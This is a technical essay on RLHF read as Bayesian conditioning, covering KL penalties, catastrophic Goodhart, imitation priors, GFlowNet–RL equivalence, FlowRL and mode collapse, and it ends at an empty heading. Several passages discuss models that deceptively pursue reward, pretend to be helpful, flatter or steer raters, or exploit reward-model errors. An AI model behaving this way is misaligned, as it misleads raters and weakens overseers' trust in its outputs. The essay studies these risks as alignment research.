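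During RLHF, expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues mention this regularity, which their Bayesian reading had not explained. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, partly explains it. If the rewards of the original model's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, reweighting the replies by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), so the posteriors for different values of β all lie on a square-root curve. Partially trained models would also lie on it if each were close to the posterior for some larger β, but the calculation doesn't establish that.

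### What is the evidence?

Conditioning requires an event to condition on. The appendix by Korbak and colleagues uses the optimality variable of the previous section, with probability exp(r). If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the event is a real one: the text is inoffensive. A reward model fitted to comparisons measures something else. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, called the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(x) − r(y)) is the odds that a rater prefers reply x to reply y. At β = 1, it follows that

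π*(x) / π*(y) = ( π0(x) / π0(y) ) × ( odds that a rater prefers x to y )

When the KL penalty's weight β is 1, the optimal model's odds of x over y are the original model's odds multiplied by the odds that a rater prefers x. This is the update that one rater's verdict for x would justify. At β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the rater's odds are raised to the tenth power, which is the update that ten independent raters would justify if they all preferred x. Suppose the original model gives x and y equal probability and 60% of raters prefer x. One verdict raises x's share of their combined probability from 50% to 60%, and ten raise it to 98%.

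Real raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. They also note that most studies recruited raters only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. If every comparison were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that 80% of raters shared the majority view. At β = 0.1, that four-to-one majority becomes odds of about a million to one.

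A commenter on *Interactions with other approaches*, a forum post by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, suspects that the penalties used in practice are too weak for the Bayesian reading, so that training resembles updating on a pretend dataset in which each example appears 50 times. The arithmetic above supports this. The optimum is still a posterior, but it is conditioned on evidence that nobody collected. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), a paper on learning from demonstrations, calls a factor built from estimated reward a "pseudo-likelihood" to distinguish it from the likelihood of data, and that term seems better here too.

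### Predictor or agent?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what kind of system RLHF produces. They treat a pretrained language model as predicting what a "camera" will show, their term for the whole procedure that collects text from the internet. The model takes a prompt as an observation, infers what sort of world would have produced it, and predicts what comes next. The *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that a model remains such a predictor after RLHF, now conditioned on something like "this reply is helpful". The alternative is that RLHF turns it into an agent that pursues reward. Developers could make a predictor safer by choosing a reward that corresponds to a safe condition, but an agent might still pursue its own objective, possibly by deception, whatever condition the developers intended.

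Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis that RLHF is a form of conditioning plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model needs some machinery for representing people who plan in order to predict human text. RLHF rewards one kind of character, so training might remove the rest and use the planning machinery directly to choose outputs. Second, a prompt supplies its condition in the input, but RLHF has to store the condition in the network. A simple goal combined with an ability to work out what earns reward may take less space to store than that condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the training, or using a KL penalty, so that the model has to keep its general predictive ability.

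They add that if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. I don't think the identity supports this. It determines how probable each reply to a training prompt should be, but not what computation produces those probabilities or what the network does with prompts unlike any in training. In their own example, a reward for helpfulness could select for "this is a very helpful AI" or for "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both can fit the same reward, and they might behave differently only in a situation that training never covered.

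Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. Hubinger and colleagues use a reward of 1 if an image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model puts a cat in one image in a thousand. Images from the target distribution contain a cat 0.3% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1, and as β goes to zero the target converges to the original distribution conditioned on a cat. The condition is less clear when the reward is for images that people find beautiful. That reward could select for a more beautiful world, for one rater's taste, or for the work of a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend using the logarithm of an estimated probability as the reward, so that developers at least know which event they are conditioning on.

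Alignment researchers were having a similar argument on their forums around the same time. Some said that RLHF trains an agent whose environment is text, because the model learns to steer a passage toward continuations that score well. They preferred to condition the model on a high human rating, as a Decision Transformer conditions on a high return. They argued that a model conditioned on ratings should reproduce the range of highly rated text, while RLHF removes any variation that lowers reward.

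The variety of a model's outputs is a poor test of whether RLHF is Bayesian conditioning. For any β above zero, the RLHF target keeps texts with equal reward in their original proportions. Critics also pointed to an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated samples, apparently without reinforcement learning, whose outputs had become repetitive too.

These critics thought the distinction was confused. Both methods produce a network that gives probabilities for the next word, and one can describe pretraining as copying an expert policy, with the internet as the expert. They asked why reinforcement learning should produce agents when training on the recorded behaviour of capable agents does not. Defenders of the distinction replied that if a text predictor counts as an agent whose goal is whatever it happens to write, then everything is an agent and calling something an agent explains nothing.

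The critics are right that neither the formula nor the output format distinguishes predictors from agents. But predictors and agents can still differ, because two targets with the same numbers can diverge when the consequences of an output change, as those of the fault-finder and the recommender did.

People also disagreed about what the model is for, which mathematics can't settle. Those who wanted a predictor, and doubted that human feedback would ever be reliable on hard questions, saw staying close to the original distribution as principled. Those who wanted a decision-maker argued that the best action is usually not random and that anyone who wants variety should reward it. They thought the penalty for moving away from the original distribution mainly keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

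The target of RLHF multiplies each reply's probability under the original model by a factor that depends only on the reply's score, so among replies with the same score, the share that are true is exactly what it was in the original model. This gives a mathematical answer to one argument from the debate. Suppose raters can judge only whether a reply is persuasive, and in the original model persuasive replies tend to be true. Filtering for persuasive replies keeps that connection, but some feared that reinforcement learning would find the easiest way to persuade, even if the replies were false. At the optimum, however, RLHF can damage truthfulness only by shifting probability toward scores at which the original model's replies were already less truthful. A network too limited to represent the target could still do worse.

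### Effects on the people who rate

We can now ask the three questions from the first section about RLHF. The prior is the original model, including the effects of any earlier training. The evidence is the reward model's score. There are two defensible answers to whether that evidence lies downstream of the model's output.

A frozen reward model is a fixed function of the prompt and the reply. Its scores and the target would stay the same even if next year's users came to dislike flattery or lost money by following the language model's advice. One round of RLHF on single replies therefore meets the definition of consequence-independence, for the same reason that the penalty on spelling mistakes did.

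In RLHF, the reward model learns its scores from people's reactions, which are effects of a text on its readers. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF as explicitly rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on evaluators' preferences, and argue that this selects for outputs that steer. Their rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers covers predicted consequences as well as realized ones. A reward model predicts how an evaluator would react, so training on its scores breaks the rule even if no evaluator reads the answer.

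The two answers agree on the facts and differ over whether a *predicted* effect counts. The reward model is an ordinary predictor, since developers fit it to recorded choices and do not reward it for influencing anyone. The effect on readers enters when developers train the language model to raise the reward model's predicted score. If the raters tended to prefer replies that agreed with them, the reward model will score agreement highly, and the language model's target will shift toward an effect that worked on earlier readers. This target can't adapt to whatever works on new readers, which limits steering. But a model can satisfy the narrow definition and still produce thoroughly flattering replies, so the broader rule of Bengio and colleagues is more useful for addressing manipulation of readers.

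The first answer also holds for only one round of training. If developers collect new comparisons of the trained model's replies and fit the next reward model to them, people's reactions to those replies become evidence used to train the model's successor.

### When the reward comes later

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes ordinary RLHF as a process in which each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, to a text. Nothing random happens between actions, and the reward depends only on the finished text. This is the deterministic case from the previous section, in which conditioning on success and maximizing penalized reward give the same policy.

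RLHF differs from Bayesian conditioning when the model talks with a user or runs a program, because events it does not control occur between its outputs. The original model's conversations conditioned on high reward would include a disproportionate number of lucky responses from users. Training can change the model's outputs but not how likely each response to them is, so its optimum is the best policy with those probabilities held fixed. In these settings, RLHF is therefore only approximately Bayesian conditioning.

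The reward can also measure what an output caused. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an example, in an experiment designed to test the KL penalty. One model plays a teacher, and Mixtral, an openly available language model, plays the student. A classifier scores how positive the *student's* replies sound, and the teacher receives that score as reward. Replacing the student with one that replies positively to insults would shift the teacher's target toward insults, even though nothing before the teacher's output had changed.

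A coding model rewarded when tests pass after it edits files is in the same position, since the evidence is the state of a machine that the model has altered. In both cases, the relevant effects are those inside the training environment. Effects after deployment change the target only if developers later train on them.

### How far the prior holds the target

Closeness to the prior offers a different kind of protection. It limits how far training can move the target, whether or not the target depends on consequences. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then

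π*(x) / π0(x) = exp( r(x)/β ) / Z ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min)/β )

because Z is at least exp(r_min/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no reply can become more than about 22,000 times as probable as before, so a one-in-a-billion reply stays below one in 45,000. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor, and the same reply could then reach about 33%. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because they limit the size of the update.

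A cap on the total KL divergence gives limited protection because it can still let very rare events become common. A policy within 10 nats of the original model (the nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) can produce an event about half the time even if the original model gave it a one-in-a-billion chance. Only events with zero probability under the original model stay impossible under every finite cap.

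When rewards have no upper limit, the bound on the ratio disappears. In an example from the forum debate, a model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one freak sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If only sentences that score above 99 are kept, the freak sentence makes up about one in 10,000 of them. Getting the same rate with a KL penalty requires a β of about 21,700. At that setting, an ordinary sentence with reward 100 is less than half a percent more probable than one with reward 0, so training achieves almost nothing. A β small enough to separate good sentences from bad ones puts nearly all the probability on the freak sentence.

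Kwa and colleagues turn this into a general result. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies may be no better in true quality than the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

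The construction moves a little probability onto extremely high rewards. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The Bayesian reading fails here too, because a heavy upper tail makes Z infinite for every β, so there is no posterior to match.

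Under slightly stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues prove that filtering for ever higher rewards also fails to improve true quality if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality. In the freak-sentence example, filtering was safe only because the threshold was modest. With a threshold above 100, it would return only the freak sentence.

They also prove that lowering β raises expected quality without limit if quality has no upper limit, quality and error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre texts have noisy scores. The highest scores then go to mediocre texts with large positive errors, and selecting for high scores again does not improve quality.

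To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the rewards from one of them, Starling 7B, looked approximately normal and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is fair evidence against heavy tails in those models, though no search could cover every text. Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and quality are independent in practice, because earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimization. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

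Bounding the reward is a simple remedy for the tail problem, because a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. Bounding does not correct errors within the bounds or a prior that is too permissive.

### When the prior is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues examine the prior, which is the model that the penalty measures a policy's distance from. Developers may trust the people whose text the model learned from, but a policy can stay close to the model and still do something those people would never do. Suppose a person never takes some action, and a model imitating that person takes it once in a million times. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

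They prove that, for an idealized Bayesian imitator, this gap allows nearly optimal pursuit of reward. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs higher prior probability. Suppose we add the clause "after event E, do whatever maximizes reward" to any of these hypotheses. If E has never happened, the original and modified hypotheses have predicted the data equally well, and the modified one is less probable only because its program is longer. Once E occurs, a policy can therefore switch to maximizing reward with a divergence from the imitator of roughly the length of the added clause in bits, however much data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

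This proves that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The teacher experiment gives some evidence on that question. Cohen and colleagues limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation and added very little divergence. An automated judge preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher in about 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher in about 89%.

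A divergence limit of 10 nats allows training to make a one-in-22,000 pattern certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They suspect that Mixtral gave the pattern too much probability because it is simple, and training then amplified it. Making conversations longer under the same total limit did not weaken the effect, so a small average divergence per token is weak evidence that behavior has changed little.

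The experiment supports only part of the theory. The proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Developers have since trained much stronger models, so that weakness should no longer reassure anyone.

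To remedy this, they propose a more pessimistic prior. It keeps every hypothesis that remains reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With a suitable cutoff, the hypotheses kept include the true description of the person with high probability. If they do, any policy within 10 nats of this prior is also within 10 nats of the person. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. But computing the prior exactly is intractable, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

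## Is sampling in proportion to reward, as GFlowNets do, different from maximizing it?

In RLHF, the posterior is the optimum of an objective people usually call reward maximization. With a generative flow network (GFlowNet), developers choose the target distribution first. They give every possible output x a positive score R(x) and train the network to produce x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of R over all outputs. An output with twice the score should then appear twice as often.

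*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets for problems such as designing new molecules. Chemists may be able to run only a few rounds of tests, with many molecules in each. Ordinary reward maximization tends to settle on one best candidate, which is a poor way to fill a batch, especially if the score is only a rough estimate.

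A GFlowNet's reward R(x) already includes the exponential that earlier sections applied to r(x). If R(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β), then R(x)/Z is the reward-tilted distribution π*. A GFlowNet trained perfectly on the β = 1 weights from the three-output example would produce A, B and C with the probabilities found in the first section. Sampling in proportion to R therefore differs from maximizing R, but it does maximize the expected value of log R plus the entropy of the output distribution. This equivalence is harder to establish when the system builds each output step by step and can reach the same output in several ways.

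### Flows through a network of unfinished objects

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time. Each unfinished object is a state, and since pieces are only ever added, no state comes up twice. Imagine water that enters at the empty object and runs through pipes to the finished ones. Write F(s) for the amount that passes through state s, and F(s→s′) for the amount that goes from s directly to s′. The flow-matching conditions are

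flow into s = F(s) = flow out of s, for every unfinished object s after the start

F(x) = R(x), for every finished object x

No water appears or disappears on the way, and each finished object receives exactly its score. The amount entering at the start must then be Z. Now follow a single drop, which takes each pipe with probability equal to that pipe's share of the flow:

P_F(s′ | s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

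The drop ends at x with probability R(x)/Z. The developers want P_F, the forward policy, but they can't compute it directly because Z is a sum over too many objects. One standard molecule task has about 10^16 states. They instead train a network to predict the flows, and reduce how much its predictions violate the conditions.

Later methods often use a condition on whole paths, called trajectory balance. For a path from the empty object s0 through s1, s2 and so on to x, it requires

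Z × P_F(s1 | s0) × … × P_F(x | s_last) = R(x) × P_B(s0 | s1) × … × P_B(s_last | x)

The backward policy P_B(s | s′) is the share of the water arriving at s′ that came from s. The left side is the total amount of water, followed forward along this path, and the right side is the amount that reaches x, traced back along it. Both give the amount that took this path. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, and the network learns Z along with the policies.

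This is enough because we can sum the equation over every path that ends at x. The backward shares total one, so the right side becomes R(x). The left side becomes Z times the probability of producing x, so that probability is R(x)/Z.

### Two paths to one object

In an invented example, someone makes a pair from two identical red blocks and one blue block, adding one block at a time. There are two paths to a mixed pair, because either colour can come first, but only one path to a red pair. Both pairs have R = 1, so a correct sampler should make each of them half the time.

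Suppose we use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with log R(x) as the reward for finishing. In a deterministic world, its optimum gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward). That is 1 for all three paths, so each path has probability 1/3, and the mixed pair comes up 2/3 of the time. (Penalizing divergence from random actions would give 3/4, because someone who starts with blue has only one way to continue.)

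*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) reports an early claim that GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning give different answers. According to this claim, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths to x, so the two methods agree only if every object has a single path. In Bayesian terms, n(x) is an unintended prior, and it can bias sampling enormously. An object made of ten different parts that can be added in any order has 3,628,800 paths, whereas one made of ten identical parts has one.

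The cure is to pay for each step according to a backward policy. Let the backward policy divide the credit for an object equally among the states that lead directly to it. The mixed pair has two such states, so each has a share of 1/2, and every other share is 1. Now add the logarithm of the share to the reward for each step:

| Path | Probability with log R only | Weight with backward shares | Probability with backward shares |
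|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Blue, then red | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red, then red | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The mixed pair now has total probability 1/2, as it should. The policy starts with red 3/4 of the time, and after a red block it adds the other red block 2/3 of the time. Trajectory balance holds with Z = 2. For the red pair, for example, 2 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1, which is its reward R.

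### The equivalence

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that this correction works for any backward policy P_B. If each construction step from s to s′ has reward log P_B(s | s′) and each finished object x has reward log R(x), with no discounting and an entropy weight of 1, then the optimal policy of this reinforcement-learning problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy. The problem's soft value function, the soft maximum from the section on control, is the logarithm of the flow.

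They also show what happens short of the optimum. The total of expected reward and entropy for any policy is

log Z − KL( paths under the policy ‖ target paths )

This is the KL identity from the first section with β = 1, applied to paths. The distribution over finished objects is at least as close to its target as the distribution over paths is to its own, so a policy that scores nearly the maximum also samples finished objects nearly in proportion to reward.

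Changing the entropy weight, which corresponds to the temperature β, also changes the correction. At β = 0.5, the path weights are squared. Each of the two paths to the mixed pair then has weight 1/4, against 1 for the red pair, so the mixed pair comes up 1/3 of the time. Multiplying the added log-probabilities by β removes this bias and makes the sampler draw in proportion to R raised to the power 1/β.

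The theorem requires a fixed backward policy because that policy is part of the reward. Developers often train the backward policy too, since this can speed up learning. Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, describe this as reinforcement learning with a reward that changes during training. Their method alternates between fitting the backward policy to paths from the current forward policy and improving the forward policy against the updated reward. If the two policies satisfy trajectory balance after training, finished objects are still sampled with probability R(x)/Z. The requirement therefore limits which training methods the theorem covers, but it doesn't make the two kinds of target different.

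The link also holds for individual training steps. When the training paths are sampled from the current policy and the backward policy is fixed, the average gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is twice the gradient of the KL divergence above. So, on average, a step of GFlowNet training points in the same direction as a step of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which directly adjusts a policy to increase its expected total.

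Conversely, engineers can train a GFlowNet's sampler with a standard reinforcement-learning method. The inventors of GFlowNets tried this in 2021 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is widely used to fine-tune language models, and it performed poorly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues explain that this attempt left out the backward-policy rewards and the required entropy term. Without them, the optimal sampler produces only the object with the highest R. Their corrected version, Ent-PPO, matched or beat the standard GFlowNet methods on tasks ranging from small grids to molecular graphs.

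Ent-PPO also penalizes divergence from the policy that collected the latest batch of data, with a weight of exactly one. This keeps the entropy term correct as the policy changes. When Zykova-Myzina and colleagues removed the penalty and trained for 16 or 32 passes on each batch, the sampler plateaued farther from its target than it did with the penalty. So ordinary policy optimization can train a correct sampler, but only with the right rewards and entropy term.

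### Two meanings of the same score

The theorem holds for any positive R, whatever it measures. Suppose researchers have records of several variables and want to know which ones cause which. A hypothesis is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a GFlowNet can build one arrow by arrow. The score is

R(graph) = P(graph) × P(recorded data | graph)

Here Z is the overall probability of the data, and R/Z is the posterior over graphs. This is Bayesian structure learning, and Gritsaev and colleagues list causal discovery among the areas where GFlowNets have succeeded. Without the correction for paths, the method would get the posterior wrong. Two arrows can be added in two orders, but a single arrow in only one. If the prior and the data made a two-arrow graph and a one-arrow graph equally probable, the uncorrected method would give the two-arrow graph twice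 the probability.

In the molecule task that Tiapkin and colleagues used, the sampler assembles molecules from building blocks, and R is a trained network's prediction of how well each molecule will bind to a certain protein, raised to a power between 4 and 16. At a power of 10, a molecule with twice the predicted score is 1,024 times as likely to be sampled, so sampling in proportion to R can come close to maximizing the predicted score.

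Training is the same for both uses when R takes the same values, because R enters the loss only as a number. Suppose two identical networks start with the same random seed and the same construction steps. R is calculated from a prior and recorded data for one network and from predicted binding for the other, but the two functions return the same values. Every update will be the same, and so will the finished samplers. Inspecting the algorithm or the trained networks would not reveal which one had been used to infer something from data.

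Only the structure learner has a factual posterior as its target, because its likelihood is the probability of measurements that have already been made. The molecule sampler is conditioned on a success that nobody has observed, like the optimality variable in control as inference. Its target can still be independent of its own consequences in the narrow sense, as in a single round of RLHF, but only until chemists test a batch of molecules and refit the binding predictor to the results.

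GFlowNet training can also use a reward that depends directly on consequences. *SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of trajectory balance to train an agent that instructs a second model, reads the result, and decides what to do next. The reward R measures how well the task was completed. As with the teacher model in the previous section, the agent's target would change if the second model responded differently.

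GFlowNets can also be trained toward the target of RLHF. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes an image generator toward its original distribution times a power of R, using reward models trained on human preferences. This target depends on predicted human reactions in the same way as the target of one round of RLHF. The generator makes an image by removing noise in steps, and the process that adds noise already provides a fixed backward policy.

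### FlowRL

Language models are a simple case for the theorem, because a model writes its tokens in order and there is only one path to each sequence of tokens. Every backward probability is 1, so no correction is necessary. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply trajectory balance to models that solve mathematics and coding problems. The target is the original model's distribution times exp(r/β), where r rewards a good final result. (Their own β is an inverse temperature, so their setting of 15 is a β of about 0.067 here.)

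Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a shift from maximizing rewards to matching a distribution, but they also prove that its objective amounts to maximizing reward and entropy together, with a term that favours text to which the original model assigns high probability. These terms make up the KL-penalized objective from the first section. GRPO, a popular method that scores each response relative to others for the same problem, also includes a KL penalty as they write it. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. These results may show that FlowRL is a better way to train, but they don't show that it has a different kind of target.

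The temperature further weakens the contrast with maximization. FlowRL rescales the rewards for each problem to have a standard deviation of one, so if the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is about 2 or more. At β = 0.067, the target then multiplies the odds of a right answer by more than a trillion. (This calculation is not in the FlowRL paper.) The target is almost exactly the original model's distribution conditioned on being right. FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the response, which sharpens the target further when the responses are equally long. Right responses of the same length keep their original proportions, so even a target this sharp can contain many different solutions.

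FlowRL's target is conditioned on the model's response being right, and nobody observed that event. On a hard problem, most of the original model's responses are wrong. The target is therefore not a factual posterior, even though the correct answer to a mathematics problem is a fact and may already be in an answer key. FlowRL uses the answer key to select responses, whereas the structure learner's records are evidence about which graph is true.

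FlowRL's gains also probably don't come from matching the distribution accurately. Trajectory balance needs Z, which FlowRL estimates with a small extra network. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network's output with random noise, and a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks went from 35.6% to 36.2%. On an artificial target with three separate peaks, both versions produced nearly uniform samples. Their own method estimates Z from the group of responses that training already collects, which in principle keeps the same target. It reached 40.9% on the same benchmarks and trained a 235-billion-parameter model stably.

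FlowRL seems to produce more varied solutions. A language model rating variety from 1 to 5 gave it 2.64, compared with 1.21 for GRPO and 3.93 for GFlowRL. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that FlowRL still minimizes KL(π‖π*), which tends to concentrate probability on solutions the model has already found, and they prefer an approximation to KL(π*‖π). Both divergences are minimized when π = π*, so the objection applies to imperfectly trained models and doesn't change the target.

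### Why GFlowNets appeared in the Scientist AI plan

The 2025 plan for Scientist AI involves the structure learner's problem on a much larger scale. It calls for a world model that generates causal theories to explain what people have observed, each with its posterior probability. The theories consist of logical statements, which can be combined in far too many ways to list. We can therefore compute the prior times the likelihood for any one theory, but not the total over all of them. A GFlowNet needs only that product. It is also meant to retain several good explanations, and the plan treats premature confidence in one theory as a danger. The plan therefore named GFlowNets as work its inference methods could build on.

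The plan also argued that training from scratch on a Bayesian objective would eliminate the risks that come from reinforcement learning. Given the theorem of Tiapkin and colleagues, any such benefit can't come from avoiding reinforcement learning algorithms. Developers could train the same theory sampler with Ent-PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by rewarding each finished theory with its log-prior plus its log-likelihood, and the optimum would be the same posterior.

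The equivalence also doesn't show that the theory sampler is a dangerous agent. In this reinforcement-learning problem, an action adds a statement to a theory, and the reward comes from a fixed prior and existing records. A theory gets no extra reward if it would alarm its readers or persuade them to give the system more computers. This protection comes from excluding a theory's effects on readers from the reward. Developers could remove it by changing only the function that calculates R, replacing the likelihood with a measure of how useful readers found each theory. The sampler would still produce theories in proportion to R, and the theorem would still hold, but readers' reactions would now shape the target.

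A GFlowNet provides the single correct answer that the plan requires for finished theories, but not for the order in which it assembles them. In the block example, a backward policy that gives red-then-blue 90% of the credit for the mixed pair makes the sampler start with red 95% of the time instead of 75%, yet each pair still comes up half the time. If developers also train the backward policy, the target doesn't determine how to split that credit. They can fix the backward policy to remove this freedom, or show readers only the finished theory so that the order doesn't affect them.

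## Does training reach the posterior, and does the route matter?

The KL identity shows that π* is the best policy, but a real training run may not reach it. A network can represent only some distributions, it learns from a finite number of samples, and its update rule may not match the stated objective.

There are three main routes to π*. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In supervised fitting, developers obtain samples from something close to π* and train the model to imitate them. In run-time sampling, developers leave the network unchanged and select among its outputs. All three would produce the same distribution if they worked perfectly, so they differ in how they fall short of π*.

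### Two directions of divergence

On-policy reinforcement learning lowers the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's outputs and is large when the model often writes something the target gives little probability. Supervised fitting lowers the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π*‖π), which averages over the target's outputs and is large when the model gives little probability to something common in the target. Each is zero only when π equals π*.

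The difference shows in an invented example where the target puts almost all its probability on 11 and 22, but the model has to sample its two digits independently.

| | 11 | 22 | 12 or 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Best model by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best model by reverse KL | 0.95 | under 0.001 | 0.05 |

The forward-KL model covers both good answers but writes a bad one half the time. The reverse-KL model is nearly always right but almost never writes 22. By symmetry, a model that nearly always writes 22 does equally well, so the optimum is no longer unique once the network cannot represent the target.

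GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the textbook labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL describe how models behave when they are too limited to represent the target. A model that could correlate its two digits would reach the same target by minimizing either KL.

The practical drawback of forward KL is that it needs samples from π*. Li and colleagues note that a delivery route through 20 cities has about 10^18 possible orders, so nobody can compute Z by listing them. A common substitute is to have the model write many outputs, discard the low-scoring ones and train on the rest. Li and colleagues instead compute the target's probabilities within each small group of outputs and train the model toward those. On a set of hard optimization problems, their method scored 43.9%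 for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. But each group contains only what the current model writes, so the method cannot bring back a solution the model has stopped producing.

The choice of target may also explain some of the effects attributed to the direction of the divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the direction to explain why reinforcement learning can erase fewer old skills than supervised training: reverse KL can move a new skill toward the target without disturbing an old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that mixes one old skill with one new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old skill's share to zero, while reverse KL toward a target that includes the old skill preserves it. This comparison changes the target as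 well as the direction, because data without the old skill define a target without it. When the supervised data include some old examples, the optimum keeps the old skill at exactly their share of the data.

### Targets that contain few answers

Even perfect training can produce a repetitive model. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two outputs under the target:

log( π*(x) / π*(y) ) = log( π0(x) / π0(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β

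At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of x over y by about 10^43. If scores vary continuously, essentially all the probability goes to one answer. If every right answer earns the same reward, the reward difference between them is zero, so they keep their original proportions. A right answer that the original model wrote a thousand times less often than another stays a thousand times rarer.

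To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The shape of the target doesn't seem to fully explain this. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it has almost no 2s only if the original model hardly ever wrote them. The runs that settled on 2 also can't have reached the target, because it favours 1.

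Their remedy, called MARA, raises the reward of each good answer by just enough to offset its lower probability under the original model. In Bayesian terms, it cancels the prior's differences among good answers and keeps the prior everywhere else. In many runs, the model then wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. Because MARA changes the target and keeps the reinforcement-learning algorithm, this result is good evidence that on-policy training doesn't have to destroy variety.

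### Targets the model cannot represent

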